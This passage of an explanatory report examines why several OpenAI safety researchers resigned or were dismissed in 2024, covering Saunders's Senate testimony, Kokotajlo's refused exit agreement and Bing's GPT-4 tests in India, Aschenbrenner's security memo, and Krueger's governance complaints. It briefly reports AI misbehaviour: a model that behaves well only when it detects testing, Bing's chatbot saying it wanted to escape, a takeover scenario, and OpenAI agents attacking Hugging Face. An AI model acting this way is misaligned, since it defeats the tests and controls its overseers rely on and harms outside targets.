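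Saunders said the superalignment team's leaders and many key researchers had "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed". His statement is better evidence that the team lacked resources than that each of these people left because of it. He was on the team until February, so he could have seen any shortage up to then himself, and Leike's complaint about computing power and Fortune's reporting both support his claim of a shortage. But Leike and Ilya Sutskever didn't resign until three months after Saunders, and Sutskever mentioned no shortage when he announced his exit.

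He had no inside view of o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing and seven months after he left. He called it the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He inferred that OpenAI might miss more dangerous capabilities in later models because, he said, it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He acknowledged that the company had pioneered some of this testing.

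Saunders predicted that AGI could plausibly arrive "in as little as three years", which would mean September 2027. As an example of how fast the technology was moving, he said that OpenAI's models had gone from failing to qualify for an international computing competition to winning a gold medal. He had trained for the same competition at school, and said the models had done better than he had. Progress at competitive programming is fairly weak evidence that a system will soon be able to do most jobs, and Saunders said that significant gaps remained.

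The three-year figure was also the early end of his range. When the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, asked for predictions near the end of the hearing, Saunders put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10 percent or more, but said it would probably take longer. According to Hendrix, Saunders said he hadn't felt comfortable working for an organisation that would not take this possibility seriously and do as much as it could to prepare. So he may have left over something he thought unlikely to happen by 2027. This is reasonable if the harm would be large enough, which is the same argument he had made about lifeboats.

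He asked the senators to require outside testing of AI systems before and after release, with the results shared, and to create an independent oversight body. He also said employees needed a clear contact in government and legal protection when they reported dangers that didn't involve a violation of existing law.

### OpenAI's response and his later work

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to Saunders's testimony. He had told the senators to expect the company to say it was improving, and it had made some changes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI introduced a Safety and Security Committee that week under Zico Kolter, with far-reaching powers to monitor safety measures. A few weeks earlier, it had agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute examine new models before and after release. These steps partly met Saunders's call for outside checks, but they did not show whether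 his account of past security weaknesses was right.

Senator Josh Hawley read out Sam Altman's earlier assurances to the Senate about extensive testing and outside review, and asked Toner whether they were accurate. She said they could be an accurate description of the company's activities, but that the real questions were how much testing and review was enough, who decided and what incentives they had. Saunders's complaint was much the same. He accepted that OpenAI tested its models, but he didn't trust its leaders to hold back a product when the tests were incomplete or the results were bad.

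Saunders continued to work on interpretability after leaving. The forum profile of William_S lists a July 2024 post, "Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust", about measures researchers use to check their explanations of how a model works internally. He then joined the technical staff of METR, which still listed him in April 2025 but described him as a former member by June 2026. In 2025 he joined other former OpenAI employees in a court brief. He does not appear to have said anything new in 2025 or 2026 about why he left OpenAI, so his explanation remains the one he gave between June and September 2024.

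## Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused the exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI's governance staff in April 2024, two months after Saunders. He gave a reason immediately and refused to sign the exit agreement, even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. In June he alleged that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without the required safety review, one of the few specific allegations made by staff who left that spring. Microsoft denied using GPT-4 in those tests but later confirmed that it had.

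### A forecaster on the governance staff

According to his LessWrong profile, Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, which researches how AI might develop. He then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which looks for ways to stop future technology from causing suffering on a vast scale. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, TIME (2024) reported.

OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to forecast AI progress. He told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that after joining he had become convinced that the industry would reach AGI by 2027, and that AGI would very probably catastrophically harm or even destroy humanity.

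His forum posts from those years show that he was also interested in how to tell when a model is becoming dangerous. In September 2023 he shared a paper on measuring situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. This matters for safety because a model that can tell when people are testing it could behave well only during the tests. In February 2024, two months before he resigned, he proposed a set of tests for self-awareness in AI systems.

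After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that runs from AGI in 2027 to an AI takeover by 2030. He told Lawfare that each step in the scenario was their best guess of what would happen next. In 2026 he proposed "Plan A", a US–China deal that would ban very rapid progress through automated AI research and delay AI far smarter than people until around 2040, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

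### The resignation

Kokotajlo told Vox that he had joined OpenAI with "substantial hope" that it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. He personally urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety", by which he meant spending more time on safeguards and less on making the technology smarter. By April 2024 he had given up, and he wrote to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as it kept trying to build AI close to human level, according to *The New York Times*.

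Kokotajlo's resignation became public on 18 April, when readers noticed a line he had added to his LessWrong profile saying that he quit OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the ...". In May he told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. He added that it had slowly become clear "to many of us" that the company would not live up to his hopes, but he didn't say who the others were.

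Kokotajlo gave the same reason in his email, his profile and his statement to Vox. He wrote the email and the profile line in April, about a month before Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI, so he can't have taken his reason from Leike's criticism. By contrast, some of Saunders's later complaints closely echoed Leike's.

All three statements are predictions about how OpenAI would behave once it was close to AGI, not accusations of a particular act. They are therefore hard to check against anything OpenAI had done by April 2024, and someone who expected AGI to take decades could have seen everything Kokotajlo saw and still felt no need to resign.

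### How he lost confidence

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gave a fuller account of his reasons, from an August interview. Kokotajlo described "the plan that we had as of 2022", under which OpenAI and other AI companies would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and make voluntary commitments about how to respond if a system crossed a dangerous threshold. The results would then serve as "inspiration and a template for legislation and regulation".

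For example, a company might develop a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It would promise to add safeguards before releasing any model that did too well on the test. Once the company had shown that this was practical, lawmakers could require the same of its competitors. The plan depended on companies accepting regulation after this voluntary stage.

OpenAI carried out part of this plan through its Preparedness Framework. Kokotajlo thought the plan failed at the legal stage, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that he and Saunders supported. He called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan, and said he was disappointed but not surprised.

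OpenAI announced its opposition to the bill in August 2024, four months after he resigned, so that can't have been a reason he left. But he evidently already doubted by then that OpenAI would accept outside rules, since the decision didn't surprise him.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that even before the board crisis of November 2023, he was worried about OpenAI's changing culture and had started to think about leaving. "In retrospect, I should have just done it," he said. The crisis "sort of sealed the deal", and it felt to him as though Altman and Greg Brockman had been "consolidating power" ever since.

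He still stayed for another five months, which he regretted. The delay makes it unlikely that he resigned in a burst of anger over Altman's return. The delay also makes it harder to tell what prompted him to leave in April, since he described nothing that happened that month.

Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. This would be a serious problem for a governance researcher, since much of the work is meant to help governments and the public prepare. It would also undermine the 2022 plan, because lawmakers can't use evaluations they haven't seen as a template.

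This complaint was about what OpenAI was doing at the time, so it didn't depend on his forecasts. But he didn't name any paper that OpenAI had blocked or altered, and it is unclear how much of the change he saw before he left. He still had friends doing AGI safety work at the company in August and may have heard about some of the change from them.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk" and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial. The reply didn't address the complaint. OpenAI had given *The New York Times* almost the same statement in June, in response to different accusations.

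Other AI researchers rejected the assumption behind most of Kokotajlo's concerns. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, among those who thought that AGI was decades away and that the safety community exaggerated its dangers. They worried that fear of AGI would lead to laws that held back innovation. If they were right about the timing, OpenAI had plenty of time to prepare and Kokotajlo's resignation was premature. Their argument is weaker against his point about publishing, because outsiders will find it harder to judge how close AGI is if researchers can't publish.

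### Refusing to sign

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he, like other departing staff, had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing vested equity. He refused to sign, explaining in comments on a LessWrong thread started by a user called simeon c that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI in the future. He added that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

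Kokotajlo's comments suggest that he had no particular secret in mind when he turned down a large sum of money to stay free to speak. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, which makes sense because he expected the company's most important decisions to be a few years away.

TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value, but thought it "probably would have been about 85%" of his family's net worth, at least. If both estimates are right, the family would have had roughly $350,000 without it, though he couldn't know what the units would eventually sell for.

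One forum user, hoping to set a precedent for other safety researchers, considered raising money to replace a large part of the equity. Kokotajlo replied that his family was doing fine and asked people not to worry. He also admitted that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

Jacob Hilton, who had left OpenAI about a year earlier, signed his exit agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", he wrote in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo's refusal shows that he put a very high value on being able to speak and that his family could manage without the money, but it isn't evidence that he had worse things to report than people like Hilton who signed.

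The confidentiality obligations Kokotajlo had accepted when he joined still applied after he left, although he took on no new ones. Unlike people who signed, he had never promised to keep the exit agreement itself secret. Fortune notes that he had spoken about giving up his equity before Hilton described his own agreement in public.

#### Whether he lost the equity

Kokotajlo very probably kept his equity. Leavers had 60 days to sign the exit agreement, and he left in April, so his deadline could not have passed before the end of May. On 23 May, OpenAI gave up its threat to cancel vested units. Kokotajlo had written that spring about "the equity I gave up", and on 29 May Fortune was still reporting that he had voluntarily sacrificed it.

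If the company kept its word, he lost nothing by refusing except perhaps some chances to sell. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that later interviewed him, wrote that his refusal "meant risking giving up millions of dollars", which suggests he risked the money but did not lose it. It is unclear whether he has since sold any of his units.

This also reconciles his story with Altman's statement in May that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's equity. That statement could be true even if Kokotajlo honestly believed in April that he was giving up the money. OpenAI backed down only after he had made his decision, so the outcome doesn't make it any less sincere.

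### The Bing allegation

In June 2024 Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI. Readers hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). His only specific complaint to the newspaper was that some employees thought Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 model into Bing without proper testing.

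Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate partner, was supposed to follow a joint procedure before using a powerful new model. Microsoft says in a description of its safety policies that the two companies set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. If a model's capabilities crossed agreed thresholds, the board would review it before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft says GPT-4 went through this review, but that doesn't settle the allegation, because the board could have reviewed the model after some Bing users had already tried it.

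The dispute concerned tests in India in 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing's chatbot had rattled users there months before it became notorious in February 2023. That month, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the search engine.

At the time, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Microsoft did not specify in the statement which model Indian users were talking to two years later.

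When *The New York Times* asked Microsoft about Kokotajlo's allegation in 2024, spokesperson Frank Shaw said that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

The date of this reversal is less certain than the reversal itself. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, places it after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on 7 April 2026. But Madhyamam was summarising another publication's work, and Microsoft may have corrected its denial earlier.

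The confirmation that Madhyamam describes covers only the use of GPT-4, while the evidence that Microsoft skipped the safety review comes from reporters. Drawing on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported the lack of approval in an extract from her book about OpenAI, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. Both investigations relied on insiders, possibly some of the same ones, so they may not be fully independent. But they make Kokotajlo's allegation much stronger than it was in 2024, when he could offer only what some employees believed.

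If these reports are right, Microsoft ran the test without approval. The criticism of OpenAI is about how its leaders responded. Hagey reported that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board about the test. According to Madhyamam's summary of *The New Yorker*, the director Tasha McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

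Madhyamam also writes that the test was "not disclosed to OpenAI's leadership at the time", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had advised against it. Perhaps "leadership" means the board, since the next example is about a director.

Hagey described another case from the same winter, in which Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Together with the test in India, this suggests that OpenAI's directors could not rely on Altman to tell them whether new versions of GPT-4 had passed safety review. These accounts support Kokotajlo's stated distrust of the leadership better than anything he described himself.

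The known consequences of the test in India were unsettling conversations, far from the catastrophe Kokotajlo feared. But his 2022 plan depended on voluntary commitments like the joint review. Microsoft boasted of creating the review "well ahead of regulation", then apparently bypassed it for a search engine within about a year.

### What Kokotajlo was in a position to know

Kokotajlo is the best source on his reasons for leaving. He stated them when he left, repeated them consistently, and was willing to give up a lot of money to remain free to do so. That is strong evidence that he believed what he said, but he could still be wrong about how OpenAI would behave in the future.

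He was also fairly measured about OpenAI. He told Goldman that he didn't regret joining, had learned useful things there and had probably made a positive difference. He accepted that some of the remaining AGI safety researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. That he volunteered these points suggests he wasn't only trying to damage the company.

His claims about Altman and Brockman are weaker. He told Goldman that he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes, and said only that it "felt like" they were consolidating power. As a governance researcher, he could see that safety-focused directors had gone and that people with his concerns had less influence, but he couldn't tell whether the two men were deliberately gathering power or running the company without much opposition after the board's attempt to remove Altman failed.

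Kokotajlo's explanation for OpenAI's direction didn't assume bad faith. He said that people's sense of what is reasonable depends on their incentives and on what most of their colleagues think, so it is no surprise when AI companies conclude that humanity would benefit if they won the race to AGI. This is plausible but hard to test from outside, because an employee who decided that OpenAI should win after carefully weighing the arguments would look much the same as one swayed by equity.

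Platformer suggested that confidentiality might explain why the former employees' accusations seemed so thin. That may well be true of Kokotajlo, who said he was still not completely free to speak. The missing details therefore don't prove that he had none, but confidentiality can't replace them as evidence. The Bing allegation became convincing because reporters found other sources and Microsoft changed its account. His claim that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff influenced what its researchers could publish would need similar support, for instance from a researcher whose paper they had held back.

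## Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who were dismissed

A week before Kokotajlo's resignation became public, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Their departures are weaker evidence of what they thought of OpenAI than those of Saunders and Kokotajlo, who chose to leave. Aschenbrenner claims that OpenAI fired him partly because he had warned its board about weak security, which the company denies.

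### Their work at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated top of his class from Columbia University at 19. He then worked for the Future Fund, a charity funded by Sam Bankman-Fried that collapsed in November 2022 along with his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team as it was starting. In an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast published in June 2024, he said he joined because he thought controlling superhuman AI was an important and solvable problem.

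Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, had proposed a way to watermark ChatGPT's output so that people could recognise machine-written text, but nobody was acting on it. Aaronson told Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, that Aschenbrenner took responsibility for pushing it forward.

Izmailov worked on reasoning, but he and Aschenbrenner had both helped write the superalignment team's December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization. In it, a weaker model supervised a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Silicon UK described the work as the team's first results and a possible way for humans to supervise superintelligent machines.

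### The first report

According to Silicon UK, The Information reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation but left unclear what the two men had leaked. Gizmodo later wrote that the alleged leaks were to journalists, but Aschenbrenner said the recipients were three outside researchers.

The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. It also said the dismissals were among the first staffing changes to become public since Altman rejoined the board in March. Within weeks, a reader replying to William_S suggested that one of the dismissals might have been "political". Aschenbrenner's alliance with Sutskever gives OpenAI's leaders a possible motive, but it isn't evidence that they acted on it.

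People who listed the departures that spring also treated the two men differently: The Decoder included both, while Hetzner named only Aschenbrenner.

### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner told Patel that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". He thought foreign actors could steal important algorithmic secrets or the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed the memo to some colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful.

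A few weeks later there was a major security incident, and Aschenbrenner sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he could tell that the leadership was very unhappy about this, and he gathered that the board had been pressing them about security. The human resources department gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo, and someone there told him that it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

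The alleged leak involved a different document. A couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, Aschenbrenner spent a day writing down ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster and sent the document to three outside researchers for feedback. It also linked to internal slides, but the link didn't work outside the company. He said OpenAI staff shared safety ideas with outsiders this way all the time.

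When Aschenbrenner asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that the company had already announced a four-year planning horizon for superalignment, and that Altman said similar things in public. This defence is reasonable but incomplete. Four years from July 2023 does end in 2027, but OpenAI had publicly set that date as a target for solving a research problem. Saying that the company was planning for AGI itself by then could have revealed more.

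In spring 2024, a lawyer called Aschenbrenner in for a conversation that "quickly turned adversarial". He said the lawyer asked about his views on AGI, how much security it needed and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis. After searching all his digital records and talking to a couple of his colleagues, OpenAI fired him.

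The company also told Aschenbrenner that it was dismissing him for being unforthcoming, as he hadn't at first remembered who received the document, and for how he engaged on policy. He had told outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project.

Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return, despite pressure. He thought the board should probably resign, but objected that the letter didn't call for an independent board. He believed Jan Leike hadn't signed either. Gizmodo had checked an early copy of the letter, but that didn't settle whether Leike had signed.

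Aschenbrenner also refused the exit agreement, giving up equity worth close to $1 million. Unlike Kokotajlo, he was just short of his "cliff", the date when an employee's first equity vests. OpenAI was offering him something he hadn't yet earned, and he acknowledged that tying equity to silence might be different in a severance deal. Still, he gave up that much to remain free to speak, which makes it more likely that he believed what he said.

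Aschenbrenner had some reasons to present himself well. Patel is a friend, and the episode came out alongside *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's long essay on AGI, and the launch of his investment firm. But he also volunteered that he had sometimes been undiplomatic and probably annoying about security, and that it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to part ways with him over their disagreements.

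### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI didn't respond when Transformer asked about the interview. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* said the company still hadn't answered the claims more than a week later, and warned readers that they had heard only one side.

OpenAI replied in July, in a *New York Times* article about an earlier hack, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

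| Question | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was security too weak? | Yes, against theft by foreign actors | Disputes his description | The memo and the company's security records |
| Did the memo contribute to the dismissal? | Yes; OpenAI told him so | No | The written warning and notes of the dismissal meeting |
| Did he leak confidential information? | No; he removed sensitive details and followed normal practice | Yes, according to what it told staff | Both versions of the document and the rules in force in 2023 |
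| Did a lawyer question his loyalty? | Yes | Not addressed in Bourgeois's quoted comments | Notes or a recording of the interview |

The two sides contradict each other most directly over the memo. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because he had already been warned over the memo. If he reported the conversation accurately, sending the memo to the board contributed to his firing, though the company might defend its denial by saying it had warned him for going around management and did not object to the concerns themselves.

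#### Which incident he meant

In the hack that *The New York Times* described, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details of its technology from an employee forum, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April but didn't tell the public or the police, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data had been stolen.

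The newspaper took this to be the incident Aschenbrenner had alluded to, but a fuller version of Bourgeois's statement, quoted by CryptoSlate, makes that doubtful. She said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company, but he said the incident he alluded to happened a few weeks after he wrote an internal memo, when he was already an employee. A footnote to Patel's transcript also says that an item previously linked there was not the incident he meant.

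So either there was a second incident, or one side has the order of events wrong. OpenAI's point about timing would be a good answer if Aschenbrenner had meant the early 2023 hack, but it doesn't address a later breach. Saunders's Senate testimony gives some support to his general complaint about security.

### Whether OpenAI punished a complaint or enforced a rule

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI enforced its confidentiality rule against him for sharing a document, but punished him more harshly because he had sent the board a memo complaining about security. By his account, he would have received a warning for the leak if he had not sent the memo.

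A lot therefore depends on why human resources warned him. Patel suggested OpenAI could argue that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command. But the board existed to oversee the company's mission, and telling directors about weak security is very different from disclosing secrets to outsiders. OpenAI's position would be stronger if the written warning was about his tone or his treatment of colleagues. If it was only about his telling the board, the company would find it very hard to deny that it had punished him for making a safety complaint.

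What started the investigation also matters. If OpenAI searched a critic's records until it found a violation, rather than looking for the source of a leak it already knew about, it was using the rule as a pretext and not just enforcing it. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI found the leak when it went through his digital records, more than six months after the document was written. That suggests a pretext, and Transformer wrote that his story sounded as if OpenAI had been looking for a reason to fire him. But he also said the company faulted him for not remembering the recipients, so investigators must have raised the document with him before OpenAI dismissed him. His account doesn't make clear whether they already knew about it when the questioning began.

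Some former colleagues described behaviour that could have made him unpopular for other reasons. One current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was willing to annoy senior people "to a degree I found alarming", and a former employee called him "a bit abrasive". These criticisms are hard to separate from the dispute, since managers may well find someone abrasive for repeatedly raising a problem they don't want to spend money on.

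Several researchers also told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had revealed to Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) OpenAI had. They said this happened at a holiday party, and two people said they had overheard it. Both men denied it through spokespeople. According to Goldman, the alleged disclosure was unrelated to the dismissal.

On the public evidence, the memo probably counted against Aschenbrenner. He gave a detailed account of what OpenAI told him, and the company answered with a brief denial. The evidence that the leak was only a pretext is weaker, because he agrees that he sent the document outside the company, and nobody can judge how sensitive it was without reading it.

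None of this can be applied to Izmailov, because The Information didn't establish what he had allegedly leaked, and Aschenbrenner said nothing about Izmailov's case when he explained his own. If Izmailov had shared similar material and had never complained about security, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI was enforcing its rule evenly. It would reveal little about Aschenbrenner's dismissal if Izmailov had leaked something much more sensitive.

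Aschenbrenner did not choose to leave, but his criticisms make it reasonable to group him with the people who resigned. There is no comparable basis for including Izmailov. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had used its promise of computing power to recruit people for the superalignment team, then hadn't kept it because something else always seemed more urgent. Leike had recently made a similar complaint, but Aschenbrenner had also worked on the team and could have seen the shortage himself.

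### What later reporting adds

Goldman's October 2025 profile repeated both sides' positions on the dismissal without resolving them, and Aschenbrenner declined to comment. It also reported that some former colleagues speculated he had started preparing his essay and hedge fund while still at OpenAI, because both appeared only two months after he was fired. Some people who worried about AI's risks also thought he had "sold out" by turning their arguments into an investment pitch.

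According to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, Aschenbrenner's fund grew to $45 billion and then nearly collapsed in July 2026, when falling technology shares forced it to sell most of its public holdings. It survived with about $10 billion. His investment record has no bearing on whether he was right about OpenAI's security in 2023.

A similar dispute broke out in autumn 2026. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information in work that included dealings with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating an attack by OpenAI's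 agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI again denied that safety concerns were the reason. It also said there had been another breach of trust that the researchers' statements didn't mention, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Like Aschenbrenner, Balesni reportedly removed sensitive details before sharing material.

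The 2026 dismissals involved different people and documents, so they can't establish what happened in 2024. The resemblance also doesn't show that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules to get rid of critics. Safety researchers often need outsiders to check their work, so a strict rule would affect them more often than most other staff even if the company applied it fairly. A better test would be whether OpenAI also dismisses people who share product plans with outsiders for feedback.

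## Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Ryan Lowe

Gretchen Krueger gave notice at OpenAI on 14 May 2024, the day Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced their resignations. She wrote about how the company ran itself and about AI's effects on inequality, rights and the environment, whereas Saunders, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner worried mainly about what would happen as OpenAI got closer to AGI. Cullen O'Keefe and Ryan Lowe, who left at about the same time or a little earlier, said far less about why they left.

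### Krueger's policy research

Before joining OpenAI, Krueger worked for New York City's Economic Development Corporation and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Gretchen Krueger*. She then spent almost five years in policy research at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out*, so she probably started in 2019.

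In 2020 Krueger helped write *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI companies could back up their promises with evidence. Companies often promise that their systems are safe, secure or fair, or that they protect private data, but outsiders usually can't check. For example, if a company says its hiring software treats men and women equally, people have to take its word for it unless it lets someone independent test the software. The report called developers trustworthy if they routinely provided enough evidence for their claims, but said that laws and people to enforce them were also needed.

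Krueger also studied the risks of models that OpenAI released, including CLIP, which sorts images into categories that the user writes. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating CLIP* that the model's biases changed with the choice of categories, so a test with one set of labels could miss a problem that another set would cause. CLIP also reproduced many gender biases, especially in the labels to which it assigned lower probabilities. A developer who accepted those labels would therefore see more bias than one who used only the most probable labels. The researchers wanted people to judge whether a new model was "better" partly by its effects on the world, and not only by its abilities.

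Krueger's work on both projects expressed concerns similar to those she wrote about when she resigned. She had been asking AI developers for evidence and for attention to present harms for at least three years, so her concerns are unlikely to have begun only when others started leaving.

### How she left

Krueger announced her resignation on X on 22 May, eight days after giving notice. She wrote that she had resigned "a few hours before hearing the news" about Sutskever and Leike and had decided independently. Business Insider reported in its headline that she quit hours before the two executives resigned, but she was describing when she heard about their exits, and they may have told OpenAI earlier.

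Krueger wrote warmly about her colleagues and said the decision had not been easy. She also thanked her manager, Miles Brundage, for "mentorship and opportunities of a lifetime", The Mainstream reported. Brundage, who had been head of policy research, stayed for another five months. When he left, he still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, and welcomed its growing investment in safety culture and processes. He knew much the same part of OpenAI as Krueger but was more hopeful about it, at least in public. He may have been more diplomatic, or the company may have improved in the meantime.

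OpenAI released former staff from its exit agreement on 23 May, Bloomberg reported, a day after Krueger's posts, so the release wasn't what allowed her to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists her among those who were never subject to the agreement, because she either didn't sign it or never received it. No public record shows which, or whether she expected to lose any equity. Unlike Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, her posts therefore don't show a willingness to give up equity for the right to speak.

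### What she wanted OpenAI to improve

Krueger wrote that "we need to do more to improve foundational things" and listed seven of them. "We" could mean OpenAI or AI developers in general, but she had just resigned from OpenAI and said she shared the two executives' concerns, so she must have been at least partly criticizing the company. She gave no examples, so the cases below come from other people's accounts and only illustrate what she may have had in mind.

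Krueger complained about OpenAI's decision-making processes but didn't identify any decision she thought was wrong. Saunders had a similar complaint about who would have the final say on releasing a dangerous system.

OpenAI's nonprofit board was responsible for holding the company's leaders accountable, but it had lost its fight with Sam Altman in November 2023.

Krueger had spent years working on verifiable claims, so a complaint about transparency was natural. It was also topical, because Vox had revealed OpenAI's secret exit agreement five days before Krueger's posts.

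Transparency depends on documentation more than people tend to notice. If nobody has written down which tests a model went through, what the results were and who approved its release, an outside reviewer has very little to review.

Krueger's phrase "policy enforcement" might refer to OpenAI's rules for its customers, such as limits on how they may use its models, or to its rules for itself. Microsoft's GPT-4 tests in India show why a good policy isn't enough if a company can ignore it.

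**"The care with which we use our own technology"** is the hardest item to interpret. Krueger may have meant that OpenAI released its models too casually, but "use our own technology" sounds more like it refers to how staff used the models at work. For instance, they might have trusted a model's answers without checking them.

Krueger asked for mitigations, meaning practical steps to reduce AI's effects on inequality, rights and the environment. AI could affect inequality by raising some people's incomes while putting others out of work. A biased model can violate people's rights by treating them unfairly, and data centres use a lot of electricity and water. Mitigation goes further than the kind of measurement Krueger had done on CLIP.

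The list is good evidence of what worried Krueger but weak evidence that OpenAI did any particular thing wrong. Nobody can check a complaint about poor documentation without knowing which documents were missing. Kokotajlo's claim about Bing at least gave reporters something specific to investigate. OpenAI didn't immediately reply when Business Insider asked about Krueger's posts.

### How her reasons compare with worries about AGI

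Business Insider reported that Krueger had quit "over safety concerns". The word "safety" doesn't appear in any of the passages it quoted from her, but the description is reasonable because she said she shared Sutskever's and Leike's concerns. Leike had explained his concerns publicly by then, but Sutskever had not. Krueger may have known Sutskever's concerns from inside the company or assumed that he agreed with Leike.

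Krueger added that she had "additional and overlapping concerns". The overlap is mostly about how a company should govern itself. Anyone who expects AGI soon will want OpenAI to make careful decisions, keep proper records and follow its own rules, because a mistake with a very capable system could be disastrous. Krueger had reason to want the same things for models like CLIP, which people were already using.

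Her criticism therefore depends less on forecasts than Kokotajlo's does. Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away could still accept almost everything on her list.

The differences are clearest in comparison with Leike's statement, which listed eight topics on which he wanted OpenAI to spend more effort. Most concerned security or the technical control of AI, and societal impact came last. He also wanted more confidentiality, whereas Krueger wanted more transparency. A company can guard its models against theft and still publish the results of its safety tests, but a detailed account of how a model failed a biological weapons test could both inform the public and help someone build a weapon.

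Their demands could also conflict over resources. Giving Leike's team the computing power it lacked could mean using more electricity, which would add to the environmental impact that Krueger wanted to reduce. The extra electricity might well be worth it, but people who agree that OpenAI should be more responsible could still disagree about that.

### Her warning about division

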